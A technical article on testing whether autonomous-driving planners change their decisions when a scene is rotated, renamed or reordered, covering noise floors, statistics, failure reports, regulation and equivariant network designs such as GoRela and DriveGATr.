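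Whether a scenario ends in a collision also varies between reruns. Of 658 scenarios that ended in a collision the first time, only 471 did so in all nine reruns, and in each rerun between 9 and 14 per cent of the 658 did not. This can mislead a tester who picks source scenes because the original run crashed. Even if rotation has no effect, some of the rotated copies won't crash, so rotating the scene will appear to make driving safer. The tester can remove this bias by rerunning the originals after choosing them and comparing the rotated copies with the new runs.

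In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each of 220 CARLA scenarios ten times with the driving model TransFuser++. In 96 of the scenarios, the number of violations changed between identical runs. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a different driving model, this happened in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

A paired test compares two runs instead of ten, so the 96 scenarios, 44 per cent of the total, don't give its noise floor. If nine of the ten runs agree and one differs, 9 of the 45 possible pairs differ. If the ten runs produced three or more outcomes, as in 46 scenarios, at least 17 pairs differ. Averaged over all 220 scenarios, two runs with identical inputs therefore disagree at least 12 per cent of the time. An excess of two or three percentage points over that rate would be hard to detect.

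Collisions with other vehicles and driving too slowly for the traffic varied most between runs, while stop-sign violations didn't vary at all, so each violation type needs its own noise floor.

Osikowicz and colleagues also report that the similarity between two CARLA runs drops below 10 per cent within 12 simulated seconds. This sounds worse than it is because their score multiplies the similarities of every observation and action so far. At 20 steps a second, 12 seconds gives 480 factors, so an average similarity of 99.5 per cent is enough to bring the product down to 9 per cent.

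The amount of noise also depends on how failure is defined. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that between 1 and 5 per cent of simulated tests gave inconsistent results, depending on the definition, and excluded those tests from its dataset. Excluding them from a paired test would be a mistake, because scenes that change outcome easily are often the close calls where direction could change the decision. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) also found that inconsistent results are common and can significantly affect what a test finds.

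### An invented example with 600 pairs

In an invented example, a tester runs 200 scenes in their original orientation and at three rotations, which gives 600 pairs. The decision flips in 24 of them, or 4 per cent. The tester also reruns each original scene three times unchanged, and the decision flips in 9 of those 600 pairs, or 1.5 per cent. The flip rate under rotation is therefore 2.5 percentage points higher than the rate for unchanged reruns.

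If all the pairs were independent, the standard error of that excess would be

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 600 + 0.015 × 0.985 / 600) = 0.0094

or 0.94 points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 0.7 to 4.3 points. But the three pairs from one scene share the same original run. If a late message makes the planner proceed in that run, and it yields in all three copies, one accident produces three flips. The pairs also share the same road and traffic, so a close call may flip at every angle while an easy scene never flips.

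Resampling whole scenes accounts for this. The tester draws 200 scenes at random from the original 200, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn scene brings all its rotation pairs and rerun pairs with it. The tester calculates the excess for the new set, repeats the procedure 10,000 times and takes the range of the middle 95 per cent of the results.

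The outcome depends on how the flips are spread across scenes. The table compares two extremes. In both, the flips between identical runs are spread in the same way but occur in other scenes.

| Where the 24 flips occur | Scenes in full agreement | Interval for the excess |
|---|---|---|
| One flip in each of 24 scenes | 88% | about 0.7 to 4.3 points |
| Three flips in each of 8 scenes | 96% | about −0.5 to 6 points |

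The flip rate is 4 per cent in both rows, but the interval in the second row includes zero, so the test hasn't established that direction matters. Adding more scenes would narrow that interval, but testing more angles on the same 200 scenes would help little. If many scenes come from the same junction or recorded drive, the tester should resample whole junctions or drives rather than individual scenes.

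Resampling fails when there are no flips, because every resampled set has none either and the interval shrinks to zero. A common approximation for the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the flip rate is 3 divided by the number of independent scenes. With no flips in 200 scenes, the flip rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent.

For planners that draw their decisions at random, comparing how often the planner yields in each orientation is a far more sensitive test than counting disagreements between pairs of runs. Suppose a planner yields in 90 per cent of runs of the original and 80 per cent of runs of the copy. Two runs of the original disagree 18 per cent of the time, two runs of the copy 32 per cent, and one run of each 26 per cent. That last figure is only 1 point above the average noise floor of 25 per cent, although the planner yields 10 points less often in the copy. In general,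 when there are two possible decisions, this excess is the square of the difference in probabilities.

### Consistency and correctness in one table

If experts have decided which manoeuvre is right in each scene, the tester can sort the pairs by correctness as well. Here are the 600 invented pairs, with two possible manoeuvres:

| | Original decision right | Original decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
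| Copy has the same decision | 540 | 36 |
| Copy has a different decision | 18 | 6 |

The flip rate counts the 24 pairs in the bottom row but leaves out the 36 in which the planner was wrong both times. Accuracy includes those errors but understates how many decisions changed. It falls only 2 points, from 93 per cent for the originals to 91 per cent for the copies, because the six decisions that rotation happened to correct cancel six of the 18 that it spoiled. Reporting all four counts avoids both problems.

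### Are pairs of similar scenes a fair comparison?

In the *Drive-P2D* benchmark, Tang, Wang and colleagues (January 2026) selected 60 pairs of front-camera images that look nearly alike and asked vision-language models to choose the best of six manoeuvres for each image. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. The paired images show similar scenes rather than rotated copies, so the right answer can differ within a pair. The product column below is the single-image accuracy squared.

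| Model | Right on a single image | Product | Right on both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 72B | 48.2% | 23.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama 90B | 32.1% | 10.3% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 27B | 42.9% | 18.4% | 10.7% |
| Qwen 72B | 44.6% | 19.9% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 4B | 37.5% | 14.1% | 5.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 39.3% | 15.4% | 5.4% |
| Phi 6B | 43.8% | 19.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama 11B | 32.1% | 10.3% | 1.8% |
| LLaVA 7B | 44.6% | 19.9% | 0.0% |

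Eight of the nine models were right on both images less often than the product. The shortfall was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for three of them and at the 10 per cent level for two more. All five have 11 billion parameters or fewer. The sample is small, and the percentages are more consistent with 56 pairs than with 60.

Tang and colleagues argue that a model using the relevant details should score close to the product, and that a much lower score is a sign that shared but irrelevant details influenced the decision. The second claim is plausible, because the right answers within a pair appear to differ in their published examples, so a model that gives both images the same answer can't get both right. LLaVA 7B was right on nearly half the images but never on both in a pair, which is what would happen if it gave both images the same answer.

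The first half is weaker, because matching the product of the two accuracies isn't evidence of good judgement. A model that picks one of six manoeuvres at random matches it exactly, since it is right on a sixth of the images and on both images in one pair out of 36. A model with real skill could also score well above the product if some pairs are easy and others hard, because it would tend to get both images in a pair right or both wrong.

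The fair baseline for rotated copies is two identical runs of the original scene, which include the planner's noise but no change of direction. Multiplying the accuracies on the two versions, as if the results were independent, gives too low a baseline because the right manoeuvre is the same in both. A perfectly consistent planner that is right 93 per cent of the time is right on both versions 93 per cent of the time. In the invented table, the planner was right on both versions in 90 per cent of pairs, above the product of 85 per cent, even though turning the scene changed 24 decisions.

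### How serious a flip is

A flip is harmless if the ego vehicle pulls out ahead of a van in the original scene and behind it in the copy, with several seconds to spare in both cases. A flip from "yield" to "proceed" at the example crossing is dangerous. A planner with six dangerous flips is more worrying than one with 24 harmless flips, even though it flips a quarter as often.

To grade a flip, the tester can simulate both decisions and record the worse result, for instance the smallest gap to another road user and any broken priority rule. Three or four levels are enough, from "both decisions safe" to "one decision causes a collision". Reporting the count at each level is better than reporting a weighted total, because the choice of weights is subjective and can reverse the ranking of two planners.

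*Drive-P2D* rates the risk of each scene on a five-point scale. Two annotators rate the likelihood and severity of a near-term collision, and a scene with an average of 4 or more is marked high-risk. The scale is useful for reporting flip rates separately for high-risk and ordinary scenes, but it doesn't measure how serious each flip is. In a high-risk scene, a change from "slow down" to "stop" may be harmless, while a change from "slow down" to "drive straight" may not be.

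The search method also affects which levels appear. *Decictor* discards every run that ends in a collision, because other tools already look for those, so its cases mostly concern inefficient routes. In one case, the ego vehicle treated a passable lane as blocked and took the next lane. A rotation test that discarded collisions would exclude its most serious flips.

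## Reporting a failure so that others can reproduce and judge it

A developer can see from a flip rate that something is wrong, but not where to look. To find the fault, the developer needs at least one pair of scenes in which the decision changes, and enough detail to rerun that pair.

### What to include

A failure report should include the original and altered scenes as complete files, with the map, the route, the signals, and every road user's ID, list position and past track. Sending only the original and a description of the rotation is risky because the developer's script may rotate the scene differently. The files also need full numerical precision because rounding coordinates could break a tie between two equally distant cars and make the failure disappear.

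The report should give the angle, direction and centre of the rotation, any shift, and a list of everything that stayed in place. In Lindvall and colleagues' drone tests, they rotated all the objects around the simulated drone but left the sun where it was. In some orientations a shadow fell on the landing pad, and the drone had trouble landing. The shadow had exposed a real weakness in the drone's vision system. A developer who knew that the scene had been rotated, but not that the sun had stayed in place, might have searched the navigation code for a dependence on compass direction.

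To repeat the runs, the developer needs the versions of the driving software, its trained weights and the simulator, along with the settings, the random seeds, and the type of computer and its workload. The tester should report every run, including those in which nothing went wrong, and give separate noise floors for the original scene and its rotated or relabelled copy.

A failure report should state whether the tester set each tolerance before or after seeing the results. It should also provide the raw outputs so that readers can try a different tolerance. They should include the decision, planned path and driven path from every run, plus the scores of the candidate paths if the planner provides them.

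The report should also grade the severity of the flip and list the checks the tester made to rule out the simulator as the cause, along with any they skipped. Before sending the report, the tester can remove road users one at a time as long as the failure persists, so that the developer has a simpler scene to examine.

### A model report for the two-car crossing

The planner, the simulator and the results in this example are invented.

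| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The planner yields when heading north but usually proceeds when the same scene is turned so that it heads west |
| Software | Example Planner 2.3 with its standard weights and settings; Example Simulator 1.8 |
| Computer | One desktop machine with no other jobs running |
| Original scene | Ego vehicle at (0, −20) m, driving north at 10 m/s, route straight ahead; car 7 at (15, 0) m, driving west at 5 m/s; level ground, no signals, priority to the right |
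| Transformation | 90 degrees anticlockwise about (0, 0), no shift; the map, route, cars, velocities and sun all turn; IDs and list order stay the same |
| Turned scene | Ego vehicle at (20, 0) m, driving west at 10 m/s; car 7 at (0, 15) m, driving south at 5 m/s |
| Runs | 30 of each scene, alternating, with seeds 1 to 30 |
| Decisions | Original: 30 yield. Turned: 28 proceed, 2 yield |
| Noise floor | Original: 0% of pairs of runs disagree. Turned: 13% |
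| Flip rate | 93% |
| Tolerance, set before the test | "Yield" means entering the crossing after car 7 has left it |
| Typical paths after 3 s | Original: stationary, 5 m before the crossing. Turned: 10 m past it |
| Severity | Breaks the priority rule and passes car 7 with about 25 cm to spare; no collision |
| Simulator checks | A copy turned by 0 degrees: 30 yield. Inputs from an original run, turned and replayed without the simulator: 30 proceed. Second simulator: not tried |
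| Other angles | 80 and 100 degrees: 30 yield at each |
| Suspected cause, unconfirmed | The ego vehicle's heading in the turned scene is 180 degrees, where the stored value jumps to −180 |
| Attachments | Both scene files, the script that turns them, and the outputs of all runs |

The replay suggests that the fault is in the planner rather than the simulator. A general weakness on westbound roads is an unlikely cause, since the planner would then probably have failed at 80 and 100 degrees too. The report covers a single crossing, so it can't show how often the planner fails elsewhere.

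### Reporting a lidar fault to Baidu in 2018

In March 2018, Zhou and Sun, two software testing researchers, reported a fault in Baidu's Apollo software that they had found by adding stray points to lidar scans and leaving everything else unchanged. Although their test did not involve rotation, the case shows how a developer may respond to evidence from a metamorphic test.

Apollo uses a map to discard lidar points outside the drivable area, then looks for obstacles among the points that remain. Extra points outside that area therefore should not make Apollo miss an obstacle on the road. Zhou and Sun took scans from Baidu's public data, scattered random points outside the drivable area, and counted the obstacles Apollo detected before and after.

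| Points added to each scan | Scans in which Apollo detected fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 of 1,000 |
| 100 | 121 of 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 335 of 1,000 |

A scan normally contained more than 100,000 points, so even the largest addition was small. In one case, ten extra points made Apollo miss a pedestrian.

The counts may understate the problem, because if Apollo lost one obstacle but wrongly detected another, the total stayed the same and the test recorded no violation. On the other hand, Zhou and Sun ran each scan only once with the added points and once without, so they didn't measure how much the results vary between identical runs. That variation could account for some of the 27 violations with ten added points, but it can't easily explain why violations became 12 times as common with 1,000.

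Zhou and Sun filed the report on Apollo's public issue tracker on 10 March. On 18 March, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Baidu's team replied to the report on the night of 19 March, about 24 hours after the crash. Zhou and Sun had no access to Uber's software, and their results don't show that it had the same fault.

The Apollo team confirmed the error with the words "It might happen" and suggested fine-tuning the models on augmented data, which includes altered copies of existing training examples. This was a possible remedy, but it did not fix the error. The MATLAB team both confirmed and corrected the lane-keeping bug.

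The software and scans that Zhou and Sun used were both public, an advantage many outside testers lack. They also based their relation on Baidu's own description of how the filter worked, which made it hard to argue that the test was unfair. With a closed system, an outsider may be unable to run the planner, and the developer may be the only one who can reproduce the failure.

### Which official channels would see it?

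Most official reporting begins with an event on the road. The table shows how the main rules and standards would treat an inconsistency that appears only in simulation.

| Rule or standard | What it covers | Must the company disclose the inconsistency? |
|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Certain crashes on public roads | No |
| US early-warning rules | A limited set of incidents with deaths or injuries | No |
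| US recall law | Defects that pose an unreasonable safety risk | Only if it reveals such a defect |
| UN rules on automated driving | The manufacturer's safety case and events in operation | Not as an event, though it may belong in the safety case |
| ISO 21448 and ISO 34502 | The company's own safety work | Not unless a law or contract requires it |

The current US order on crash reporting is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) from NHTSA, the road safety regulator, and it runs until April 2028. It covers automated driving systems, including prototypes, and driver assistance that controls both steering and speed under human supervision. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days and certain less serious crashes of automated vehicles the following month. In 2026, according to a notice from the U.S. Department of Transportation, NHTSA asked the White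 House budget office to reinstate its approval for collecting the reports.

Under this order, a crash requires a physical impact on a public road. A simulated collision doesn't count, and neither would the near miss in the model report if it happened on a real street, because the cars don't touch. The event could count if the driver of car 7 swerved and hit a wall, because the order also treats a vehicle as involved in a crash if its steering, braking or acceleration contributed to another vehicle's impact.

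Reports under the older early-warning rules are even less likely to reveal a planning fault. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), they arrive quarterly, require a third party to have alleged a defect and don't identify vehicles with automated driving systems.

US recall law depends on whether a vehicle has a defect, so it can apply before anyone has crashed. Manufacturers must keep vehicles and their driving software free of defects that pose an unreasonable safety risk, or recall them if such a defect is found. NHTSA also says in its crash-reporting order that it considers information about incidents without a crash and may open an investigation.

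A rotation failure in simulation could therefore lead to a recall, but a changed decision alone would be weak grounds. The regulator would need evidence that vehicles on the road run the same software and that the fault creates a serious enough risk. Repeatedly pulling out in front of a car with priority might qualify, but switching between two safe gaps in traffic probably would not.

US regulators may eventually test driving behaviour more directly. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was working on new requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave. A planned rule listed by OMB, the White House budget office, would begin by asking the public how to assess automated driving. The eventual tests would have to be objective, practicable and repeatable. A paired test could meet these criteria if it includes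 enough runs to account for noise.

A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belong to different international agreements.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force and can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the agreement on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The other text has no direct force in national law. Each country has to start its own process for incorporating it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

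According to a summary in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the global text requires manufacturers to test their systems virtually, on a track and on real roads. They must then present a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely. Both texts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to the UN session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

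That approach takes rotation failures into account without setting a flip rate that a system must achieve. If a manufacturer knows that its planner sometimes ignores priority when heading west, it would struggle to make an honest safety case without addressing the fault. But the duty to report events after deployment wouldn't cover a failure in simulation. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, says the draft global text requires notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports of serious events and periodic reports of trends during operation.

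The details may become clearer as authorities apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes draft guidance on the evidence manufacturers should provide. Officials held a first workshop in October on applying both texts.

The EU's approval rules have a similar division. According to their introduction on EUR-Lex, they set criteria for judging a manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from virtual tests, and separately specify which data the manufacturer must report from vehicles in use. An inconsistency found in simulation would fall under the validation criteria.

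ISO 21448 concerns the safety of a system's intended functionality, which includes hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't handle a situation, such as when a planner fails at one heading. ISO 34502 sets out a framework for evaluating automated driving through test scenarios, which could supply source scenes for a paired test.

Iqbal's doctoral thesis on simulation platforms relates metamorphic testing to both ISO standards. The broader argument is that standards provide agreed scenarios, and metamorphic relations can be used to judge the results. The case studies use protocols such as Euro NCAP, so there is stronger practical evidence for combining metamorphic testing with those protocols than with the two ISO standards.

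A company that follows ISO 21448 has good reason to record a rotation failure and assess the hazard. But ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, so following one doesn't in itself oblige the company to tell a regulator or the public.

### Should developers publish their flip rates?

Publishing test results would let outsiders check some of a developer's claims. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. Independent testers with access to the software could repeat a paired test and compare their figures with the published ones. They could also rerun the scenes after a software update to see whether the planner had become more sensitive to direction.

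The case against publishing is that a single percentage can mislead. Consumer Reports makes a similar point about crash counts, which can't support an informed judgement of safety without the number of miles driven. For flip rates, readers also need to know how often the tested situations occur on the road and how many of the flips are dangerous. Two invented systems show how much this can matter:

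| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate above the noise floor | 4% | 1% |
| Share of those flips in which one decision is dangerous | 5% | 10% |
| Similar scenes per million km | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected dangerous decisions per million km | 2 | 25 |

The last row is half the product of the first three, because a car meets each real scene in only one orientation. Halving assumes that the safe and dangerous orientations are equally common. System B has a quarter of System A's flip rate but makes 12.5 times as many dangerous decisions linked to direction. Neither total includes scenes in which a system makes the same dangerous decision in every orientation.

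Ranking developers by flip rate could also penalize careful testing. A developer that looks for close calls will find more flips than one that tests on empty roads, even if their planners are identical. Once the scenes are public, a developer can also train on them and lower its flip rate without fixing the fault in other scenes.

Published safety data can contain errors even in simple categories. NHTSA says that companies sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and that it is working with them to correct the records. Flip rates depend on more choices than these categories do, including the scenes, angles, tolerances and the definition of each manoeuvre.

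A developer could release a fixed set of scenes for others to rerun and keep a second set with an independent tester, who can check whether the planner was trained on the first. Alongside the flip rate, the developer should publish the noise floor, the number of flips at each level of severity and an estimate of how often such scenes occur where its vehicles drive. Without that estimate, engineers can still use the flip rate to compare two versions of the same planner on the same scenes, but the public can't use it to judge which company's cars are safer.

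## Removing the dependence on direction, order and names

Once a paired test shows that driving decisions depend on direction, order or names, engineers can change the inputs, the training data, the network or how they combine its outputs. These remedies differ most in what they guarantee.

| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Convert every input to one standard frame | The network receives the same numbers after any turn or shift, up to rounding | One cheap conversion, which a single missed input can undo |
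| Train on rotated copies | Nothing | Longer training |
| Encode only relative positions | The layers that use them ignore a scene rotation | Memory that grows with the square of the number of objects |
| Build the network from equivariant layers | The network's output is invariant or equivariant, up to rounding | Fewer possible designs, and some extra time and memory |
| Average over K orientations | Consistency across those K orientations only | K runs per decision |
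| Combine road users by sums or attention | The same output for any list order | Little, if every road user fits |
| Write prompts in standard wording | The same prompt for turned or renamed scenes | Conversion rules; a bias towards one wording can remain |
| Shuffle names or options and take a vote | Consistency only if the software runs every order | Several runs per decision |

### One standard frame

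The easiest remedy is to convert every input to the ego vehicle's frame, and choosing a good frame can help a great deal. In September 2026, *What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner* measured the benefit for robot motion planning in general, not for driving. A small spherical robot had to cross a cube containing 40 obstacles. When the network used world coordinates, 14.60 per cent of its paths through unfamiliar layouts avoided every obstacle, compared with 15.6 per cent for a straight line from start to goal. The same network design reached 51.10 per cent when the origin was midway between start and goal and the first axis pointed towards the goal.

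In three dimensions, this frame still leaves the rotation about the line from start to goal free. On a flat road, the ego vehicle's position fixes both translations and its heading fixes the only rotation.

The frame also has to be stable. If a planner pointed the frame's first axis at a parking space 1 m away, a 10 cm sideways error in the vehicle's position would turn the frame by almost 6 degrees. Aligning the axis with the vehicle's heading avoids this problem, because the heading doesn't become less reliable as the vehicle nears the goal.

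### Rotated copies and averaged outputs

Training on rotated copies does not change the network's design or add computation in the car, but the network learns the symmetry only approximately. In the robot study, training on randomly rotated and shifted copies raised the success rate by at most 2.1 percentage points, to 17.5 per cent. A network using the start-goal frame reached 45.5 per cent with the same number of passes through the data. Longer training might have narrowed the gap.

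*What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner* also measured how far each network was from being equivariant. Let f be the network and R_k a rotation by k × 360/K degrees. Averaging over K orientations gives

(Af)(x) = (1/K) Σ R_k⁻¹ f(R_k x)

which means turning the input, running the network, turning the output back and taking the mean. The measure is the size of f − Af divided by the size of Af. Training on moved copies lowered it from 0.0881 to 0.0181, almost the same as the 0.0174 measured with the start-goal frame. The two networks were therefore about equally consistent, although their success rates differed by 28 points.

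An engineer can also use the average Af as the planner's output. This needs no retraining, but it can remove only the part of the error that varies with orientation. In the robot study, averaging over the one remaining rotation raised the success rate by just 0.68 points.

Averaging whole paths would be dangerous. If a planner passes a parked car 1.5 m to the left in one orientation and 1.5 m to the right in another, the average path hits the car. Averaging the scores for each manoeuvre or taking a majority vote is safer. If a planner wrongly proceeds at the two-car crossing only when heading west, a vote over four quarter turns would give three votes for "yield" and one for "proceed", whichever of the four headings the ego vehicle started from. A scene turned by 45 degrees would produce four other headings, so the vote could still differ there.

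Voting also assumes that the network can handle every orientation it receives, but a network trained only in the ego vehicle's frame, such as AD-MLP, may not be able to.

### Standard wording and shuffled names for language models

The same two ideas apply to prompts. Software can describe the other car in the two-car example as "20 m ahead and 15 m to the right" in either orientation, so no compass word reaches the model. It also has to convert the route, so "head north" becomes "go straight on".

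Vehicle numbers can also follow a standard rule, such as nearest to farthest. This removes the effect of arbitrary tracker IDs, but two cars can swap numbers when one moves slightly. A description such as "the car approaching from the right" can replace the number if only one car fits it.

If the model favours the first answer option, always listing the options in the same order makes that preference permanent. With "yield" always first, the vehicle would be consistently overcautious, and a test that kept the same order wouldn't show why.

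Shuffling the options during training reduces such a preference but doesn't eliminate it, as the *Maya a1* experiments showed. A stronger remedy is to run the model on every order of the options, six for three options, and vote on the manoeuvre. At 260 milliseconds per run, the speed of the small model in *Commit2Drive*, six runs in sequence take 1.56 seconds. In that time, the ego vehicle in the example would travel 15.6 m of the 20 m to the crossing. Running all six at once would avoid the delay but require more hardware.

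None of the driving studies described earlier compares these remedies on the same prompts. Standard wording seems better for compass directions, since it removes the irrelevant words without adding running time. Shuffling makes more sense for option letters, because the prompt has to list the options in some order.

### Encoding only relative positions

Coordinates in the ego vehicle's frame stay the same when the whole scene is rotated, but the frame turns with the vehicle. During a U-turn, the coordinates of all other road users change even if they move as before. A network that predicts their paths from those coordinates may then receive unfamiliar inputs.

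To avoid this, Cui, Casas and colleagues (2022), in *GoRela*, described each pair of objects without any shared frame. For objects i and j with positions c and headings h, written as vectors of length one, let v = c_i − c_j. GoRela uses the length of v, the sine and cosine of the angle between the two headings, and the sine and cosine of the angle between v and h_j. With the other car as i and the ego vehicle as j, the two-car example gives:

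| | Original scene | Turned scene | Mirrored scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | (15, 20) m | (−20, 15) m | (−15, 20) m |
| Length of v | 25 m | 25 m | 25 m |
| Cosine of the angle between v and the ego heading | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sine of that angle | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

The sines are essential because, with only distances and cosines, a network couldn't distinguish a car on the right from one on the left, so it couldn't apply a priority-to-the-right rule.

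GoRela combines information from neighbouring objects by taking the maximum of each feature, so the order in which the objects are listed has no effect. Its map features don't depend on the vehicle's position, so engineers can calculate them before the drive.

Cui and colleagues tested GoRela by rotating validation scenes about the ego vehicle and sorting them into eight 45-degree ranges. GoRela's error was almost constant across the ranges, while the comparison models' errors varied much more. Cui and colleagues believe GoRela's small remaining variation is due to the fact that each range contained different scenes. Running every scene at every angle would have removed that uncertainty.

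GoRela had an error of 1.08 m at the end of its best predicted path, against 1.43 m for a version with ordinary coordinates and a simpler network. GoRela also outperformed the comparison models with 90 per cent less training data.

### Why relative attention ignores a scene rotation

Many newer models use attention, which lets each object gather information from the others with different weights. Let p_n be the pose of object n, written as the motion that takes the map's origin and axes to that object. The pose of object m relative to object n is then p_n⁻¹p_m. If T turns or shifts the whole scene, it cancels out, as it does for the camera poses in *π³*:

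(Tp_n)⁻¹(Tp_m) = p_n⁻¹p_m

The network also gives each object three lists of numbers, called a query q, a key k and a value v, which it calculates from facts such as speed and size. In the form used by Pronovost, Boloor and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Memory SE(2) Invariant Attention*, the score for a pair of objects is

b_nm = q_nᵀ φ(p_n⁻¹p_m) k_m

where φ turns the relative pose into a matrix. A softmax function converts the scores into weights a_nm that add up to 1 for each n, and the output for object n is

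o_n = Σ_m a_nm φ(p_n⁻¹p_m) v_m

T has disappeared from every term, so the output doesn't change when the scene turns. The next layer starts from these outputs and the same relative poses, so the same argument applies to it. Reordering the objects only changes the order in which the software adds the terms, so each object keeps its output.

Attention can also produce outputs that turn with the scene. *SE(3)-Transformers* (2020) combines invariant attention weights with equivariant values. If the values are arrows that turn with the scene, their weighted sum turns too, as a path in map coordinates should.

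The difficulty is the number of pairs. A scene with n objects has n² relative poses, so 600 objects have 360,000 and 1,200 objects have 1.44 million. If the software stores 128 four-byte numbers for each pair, one layer takes about 184 MB for a scene of 600 objects. Training a six-layer network on eight such scenes at a time would take almost 9 GB for these numbers alone.

Ordinary attention also compares every pair, but optimised software such as FlashAttention never stores the full table. FlashAttention can't be used directly here because φ depends on both objects at once.

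### Saving memory by splitting each pair

Pronovost and colleagues, who work at the driverless-car company Zoox, looked for a φ that splits into one part for each object:

φ(p_n⁻¹p_m) = φ_q(p_n) φ_k(p_m)

The software can then apply each part to its own object and use FlashAttention without modification. Memory use grows linearly with the number of objects, but computation still grows quadratically.

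For headings θ, the split is exact, because a rotation by θ_m − θ_n is a rotation by −θ_n combined with one by θ_m. The distance of object m ahead of object n is harder:

(x_m − x_n) cos θ_n + (y_m − y_n) sin θ_n

A term such as x_m cos θ_n combines values from both objects, so Pronovost and colleagues approximate this part with a Fourier series, a sum of sine and cosine waves. With positions scaled to within 4 units of the origin, they need 18 terms to reduce the average error to about 0.001, similar to the rounding error of the 16-bit numbers that FlashAttention normally uses. Each doubling of this maximum distance requires about 50 per cent more terms.

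The invariance is therefore approximate, and moving a scene far from the origin can weaken it. An error of 0.001 will rarely matter for a path, but it could reverse a decision between two manoeuvres with almost equal scores.

An exact split is also possible with the standard 3 × 3 matrix for a turn and a shift, but it puts raw coordinates into the calculation. Pronovost and colleagues compared both versions in a traffic simulation model trained on a private set of 33 million scenarios. The errors are average distances between the recorded path and the closest of 16 simulated paths.

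| Position encoding | Built to ignore | Error on straight paths | Error on turning paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | Neither shifts nor turns | 1.90 m | 2.98 m |
| Relative x and y along the map's axes | Shifts | 1.78 m | 2.69 m |
| Exact split | Shifts and turns | 1.82 m | 2.70 m |
| Fourier approximation | Shifts and turns, approximately | 1.79 m | 2.60 m |

Ignoring shifts accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement on turning paths, and the exact version did no better than the one that ignored shifts alone. Pronovost and colleagues didn't compare their method with training on rotated copies, and they measured accuracy rather than how much the output changed when the scene was rotated.

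### DriveGATr

The traffic model by Xu and colleagues, published in April 2026 and called DriveGATr, is exactly equivariant apart from rounding, and it too avoids storing every pair. It represents each pose by eight numbers, together called a multivector. Three of them describe the object's position and three describe the line through it along its heading. Algebraic rules then specify how a turn or shift u changes a multivector x, which becomes uxu⁻¹. Every layer L that processes multivectors satisfies

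L(uxu⁻¹) = u L(x) u⁻¹

so turning a layer's input turns its output in the same way. Xu and colleagues prove this for each type of layer. Their layers don't have the same symmetry under mirroring, which is appropriate for traffic that keeps to one side.

Attention in DriveGATr also has to take distance into account. For an object q at (x_q, y_q) and an object k at (x_k, y_k), the negative squared distance is

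−(x_q² + y_q²) − (x_k² + y_k²) + 2x_q x_k + 2y_q y_k

Each term is the product of a quantity computed from q and one computed from k, either of which can be 1, so standard attention software can calculate the sum. In the two-car example, the sum is −400 − 225 = −625, or −(25 m)², both before and after the quarter turn.

The model still needs an origin near the scene because the formula subtracts large squares. At 100 km from the origin, the squares are around 10 billion, where neighbouring single-precision numbers are 1,024 apart, so the 625 would be lost to rounding.

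After each group of layers, DriveGATr converts the multivectors into each road user's own frame and adds the result to features that don't change with rotation, such as speed. It uses these features to choose one of 2,048 possible actions for each road user.

When Xu and colleagues applied their 90-degree turn and 100 m shift to DriveGATr, its trajectories matched the originals, unlike those of the two comparison models that lack rotation equivariance. The paper shows this only in pictures of example runs and reports no average distance, flip rate or number of scenes. The proof is stronger evidence for DriveGATr than the pictures, which suggest that the code behaves as the proof predicts.

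The realism scores cover many more scenes. Each model received one second of recorded traffic and simulated the next eight seconds 32 times. The score combines measures of how closely the simulated speeds, interactions and use of the road resemble those in real traffic. The last column gives the average distance between the recorded paths and the closest of the 32 simulations.

| Model | Parameters | Treatment of direction | Realism | Distance |
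|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 3 million | Rotated training copies | 0.7257 | 1.67 m |
| Transformer with relative encodings | 3 million | Equivariant | 0.7251 | 1.75 m |
| Transformer with DRoPE | 3 million | Equivariant to shifts only | 0.7206 | 1.92 m |
| DriveGATr | 3 million | Equivariant | 0.7620 | 1.42 m |
| DriveGATr, larger | 30 million | Equivariant | 0.7636 | 1.37 m |
| BehaviorGPT | 3 million | Relative encodings | 0.7438 | 1.38 m |
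| SMART | 7 million | Relative encodings | 0.7678 | 1.35 m |
| SMART with closed-loop fine-tuning | 7 million | Relative encodings | 0.7709 | 1.30 m |

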